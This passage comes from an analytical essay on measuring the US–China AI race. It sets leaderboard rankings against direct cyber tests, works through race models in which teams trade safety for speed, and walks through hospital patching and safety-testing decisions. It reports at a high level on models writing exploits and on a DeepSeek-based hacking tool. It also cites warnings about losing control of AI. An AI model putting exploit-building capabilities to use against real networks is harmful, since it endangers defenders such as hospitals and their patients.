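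The same direct test can support two different messages. When the US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, published the Kimi K3 result, it concluded that the model was significantly below the strongest American ones. TechInformed led with the fact that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack. Both were accurate. The first message matters to someone comparing countries, while the second matters to someone who runs a small, badly defended network.

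### What a mistake costs

Officials who wrongly believe a rival has caught up may cut safety work to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

An experiment gives this worry modest support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and just after their opponent had chosen it.

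The researchers had not planned these analyses, and the data didn't support the hypotheses they had registered. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of their full model (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Overestimating a rival can also lead to restrictions that hurt defenders. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher who uses frontier models to anticipate new kinds of attack feared that restricted access would make it harder for defenders to do so. The article quoted no official who blamed a leaderboard for the restrictions.

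The opposite mistake is to assume that rivals are too far behind to matter. In May, PYMNTS reported that Mythos had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic was keeping secret because so few had been fixed. Anyone who believed that attackers were years from having such a model would have seen little reason to fix them quickly.

A model can also do harm while well behind the leader. The House committees describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. AISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which was itself months behind the frontier. For this reason, CNAS argues that governments should judge "what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are".

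### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how beliefs about rivals affect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

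A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these are equal:

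*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.3, the chance is 70%. A narrow lead is dangerous because the leader can't take many precautions without being overtaken.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

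| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher *μ* means skill matters more relative to cutting corners, so the risk falls. In the second and third rows, knowing the rival's capability increases the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. The last row shows that this result can reverse when the teams are less hostile.

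The model assumes that the teams' information is accurate, so it doesn't cover misleading leaderboards. But its safety formula suggests the harm a misleading leaderboard could do. A leader who is ahead by 0.8 but believes the lead is 0.3 would choose the lower safety level suited to a 0.3 lead, needlessly raising the chance of disaster from 20% to 70%.

The result about public knowledge depends on other strong assumptions: that the best score always wins, that the teams choose once and can't react to each other, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Later researchers changed some of these assumptions and got different answers.

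Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a team's lead in score, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. When luck matters more than this, public knowledge is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart stop competing so hard.

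In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Each may be willing to slow down as long as it would notice if the other didn't. Transparency makes the race safer in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to maintain.

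Sharing research could have a larger effect than sharing scores. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which no laboratory can get ahead if all of them publish their capability findings immediately, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this, because developers delay them and keep some research private.

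A wide lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in the same model, a larger gap between bitter enemies raises the risk.

### The missile gap

The United States misjudged a lead in this way between 1957 and 1961. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

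Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The launch was good evidence that Soviet rockets worked, but not of how many missiles the factories had made. Both sources of the high numbers also stood to gain from them, since Khrushchev wanted concessions and the Air Force would receive the missiles that a high estimate justified. The build-up continued after the estimate was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

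This was a race to produce more of a known weapon, so it is weak evidence about how AI developers would treat safety. It is better evidence that a misjudged lead can drive spending for years.

### When an overall score is good enough

People use overall scores partly because they often have nothing else. Kimi K3 was ranked on the Intelligence Index before the government institutes published their first cyber result for it, and Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 apparently still have no such result. Evaluators also keep many biology results secret. Someone who has to act this month may reasonably prefer a weak guide to none, and the seven-month overall lag was a usable guide to when open models would be able to write exploits.

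For some questions, general ability is the right thing to measure. A model that is good at most office, coding and research tasks could raise a country's output or speed up its science, even if it is mediocre at hacking. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage. If that bet is right, a composite index roughly measures what matters.

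The bank describes China's strategy as a bet on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. An index can't show who is ahead on either. In July, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, even though American models led the Intelligence Index. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Forecasting economic leadership therefore requires prices and usage figures as well as scores.

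### A procedure

Someone who has to make a decision that depends on the race can take six steps:

1. Name the decision. "Who is winning?" is too vague to act on, but "Should we install patches within three days?" is not.
2. Choose the skill and the level of access (held, served or downloadable) that the decision depends on.
3. Look for a direct test of that skill. It should give every model the same token budget and comparable tools, and should state whether safeguards were on.
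4. Use the overall gap only as a weak starting point.
5. State a range instead of a single number, and check whether the decision would change anywhere within it.
6. Discount sources that benefit from the answer.

The fourth step can be put into numbers. In the earlier example with two top models, the overall leader had a 59% chance of also leading in a particular field. Suppose that a direct test picks the stronger model 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that it favours the other model. The odds that the other model is stronger are then

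(41/59) × 9 ≈ 6.3 to 1

or about 86%, so one good test outweighs the overall ranking. A poor test that is right only 60% of the time would leave the chance at about 51%.

The sixth step works the same way. Suppose a neutral laboratory would report "the rival has caught up" in 90% of cases where it was true and 10% of cases where it was false. Its report multiplies the odds that the rival has caught up by nine. If a company that gains from being believed would say the same in 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones, its statement multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

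Anthropic, for example, argues in a policy paper that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and copying American models. A small gap makes tighter controls, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors, seem more urgent. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of dogmatism on the subject. But a source with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and CAISI's ranking gave some independent support to Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3.

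### A hospital's patches

Suppose a hospital's security manager is deciding in December 2026 whether to install urgent patches within three days instead of thirty. The relevant skill is turning a published fix into a working exploit, and the relevant models are the ones anyone can download, because a ransomware gang can run those without being watched.

In a direct test in October, GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox's security fixes. The hospital's other software may be harder or easier to attack than Firefox. But criminals can already download a model with this skill, so the manager doesn't need to know how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

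The manager doesn't need a precise forecast of attacks either. If faster patching costs an extra $100,000 a year and would prevent a $4 million loss whenever someone tries such an exploit, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of an attempt exceeds

100,000 / 4,000,000 = 2.5%

These sums are invented, but the manager can replace them with the hospital's own. The manager should be wary of estimates from companies that sell protection against AI attacks.

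A lag becomes useful when the manager plans for attacks that no downloadable model can yet carry out, such as GPT-6 Astra's on better-defended networks. If an open-weight model matches Astra between January and April 2027, as past lags suggest, the hospital has one to four months to prepare, and possibly longer for attacks with many steps. Planning for one month is still sensible, because preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, advised boards in June to make sure their controls would work in a real incident. For a hospital, that could mean rehearsing how to treat patients and restore its records with the network down.

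### An official's safety tests

Suppose an American developer asks a government official to cut the safety testing of its new model from eight weeks to two, because a Chinese model has just come second on a public index. The official has to decide whether the extra six weeks of testing could make the country lose its lead in something important. The skills that matter for this decision are cyber attack and AI research, not web design or office work, and the relevant models include those that Chinese developers have not released.

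Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers may well "have things privately that are really, really good". Nobody outside China can test those models, but the official can have the new public model tested. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 within a week, and CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The testers should give both countries' models equal token budgets and switch off the safeguards where they can.

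Until the results arrive, the official can start from the cyber tests in which leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. A wider range of two to ten months would be reasonable. The low end allows for better models that Chinese developers may be keeping private, and the high end allows for the large American advances of the autumn. Biology and AI research need wider ranges because few tests compare the two countries' newest models.

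Six weeks is less than even the shortest lead in the range for cyber capabilities, so the cyber evidence is no reason to cut the testing. The developer that supplied the index ranking also wants to release its model sooner, which is a reason to discount its argument. If a direct test showed that the Chinese model was only a few weeks behind, the decision would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that developers are also most tempted to skip precautions when the gap is this small.

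The official must also decide whether to publish the test result. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that publishing adds danger mainly when a small lead is likely to decide the race. A small lead in hacking skill probably isn't decisive, since rivals have caught up within months and defenders can repair their systems. The hospital's manager also needs the result, so the official should publish it. The decision is harder for a test of how well a model automates AI research, because a small lead there might help a developer build a larger one.
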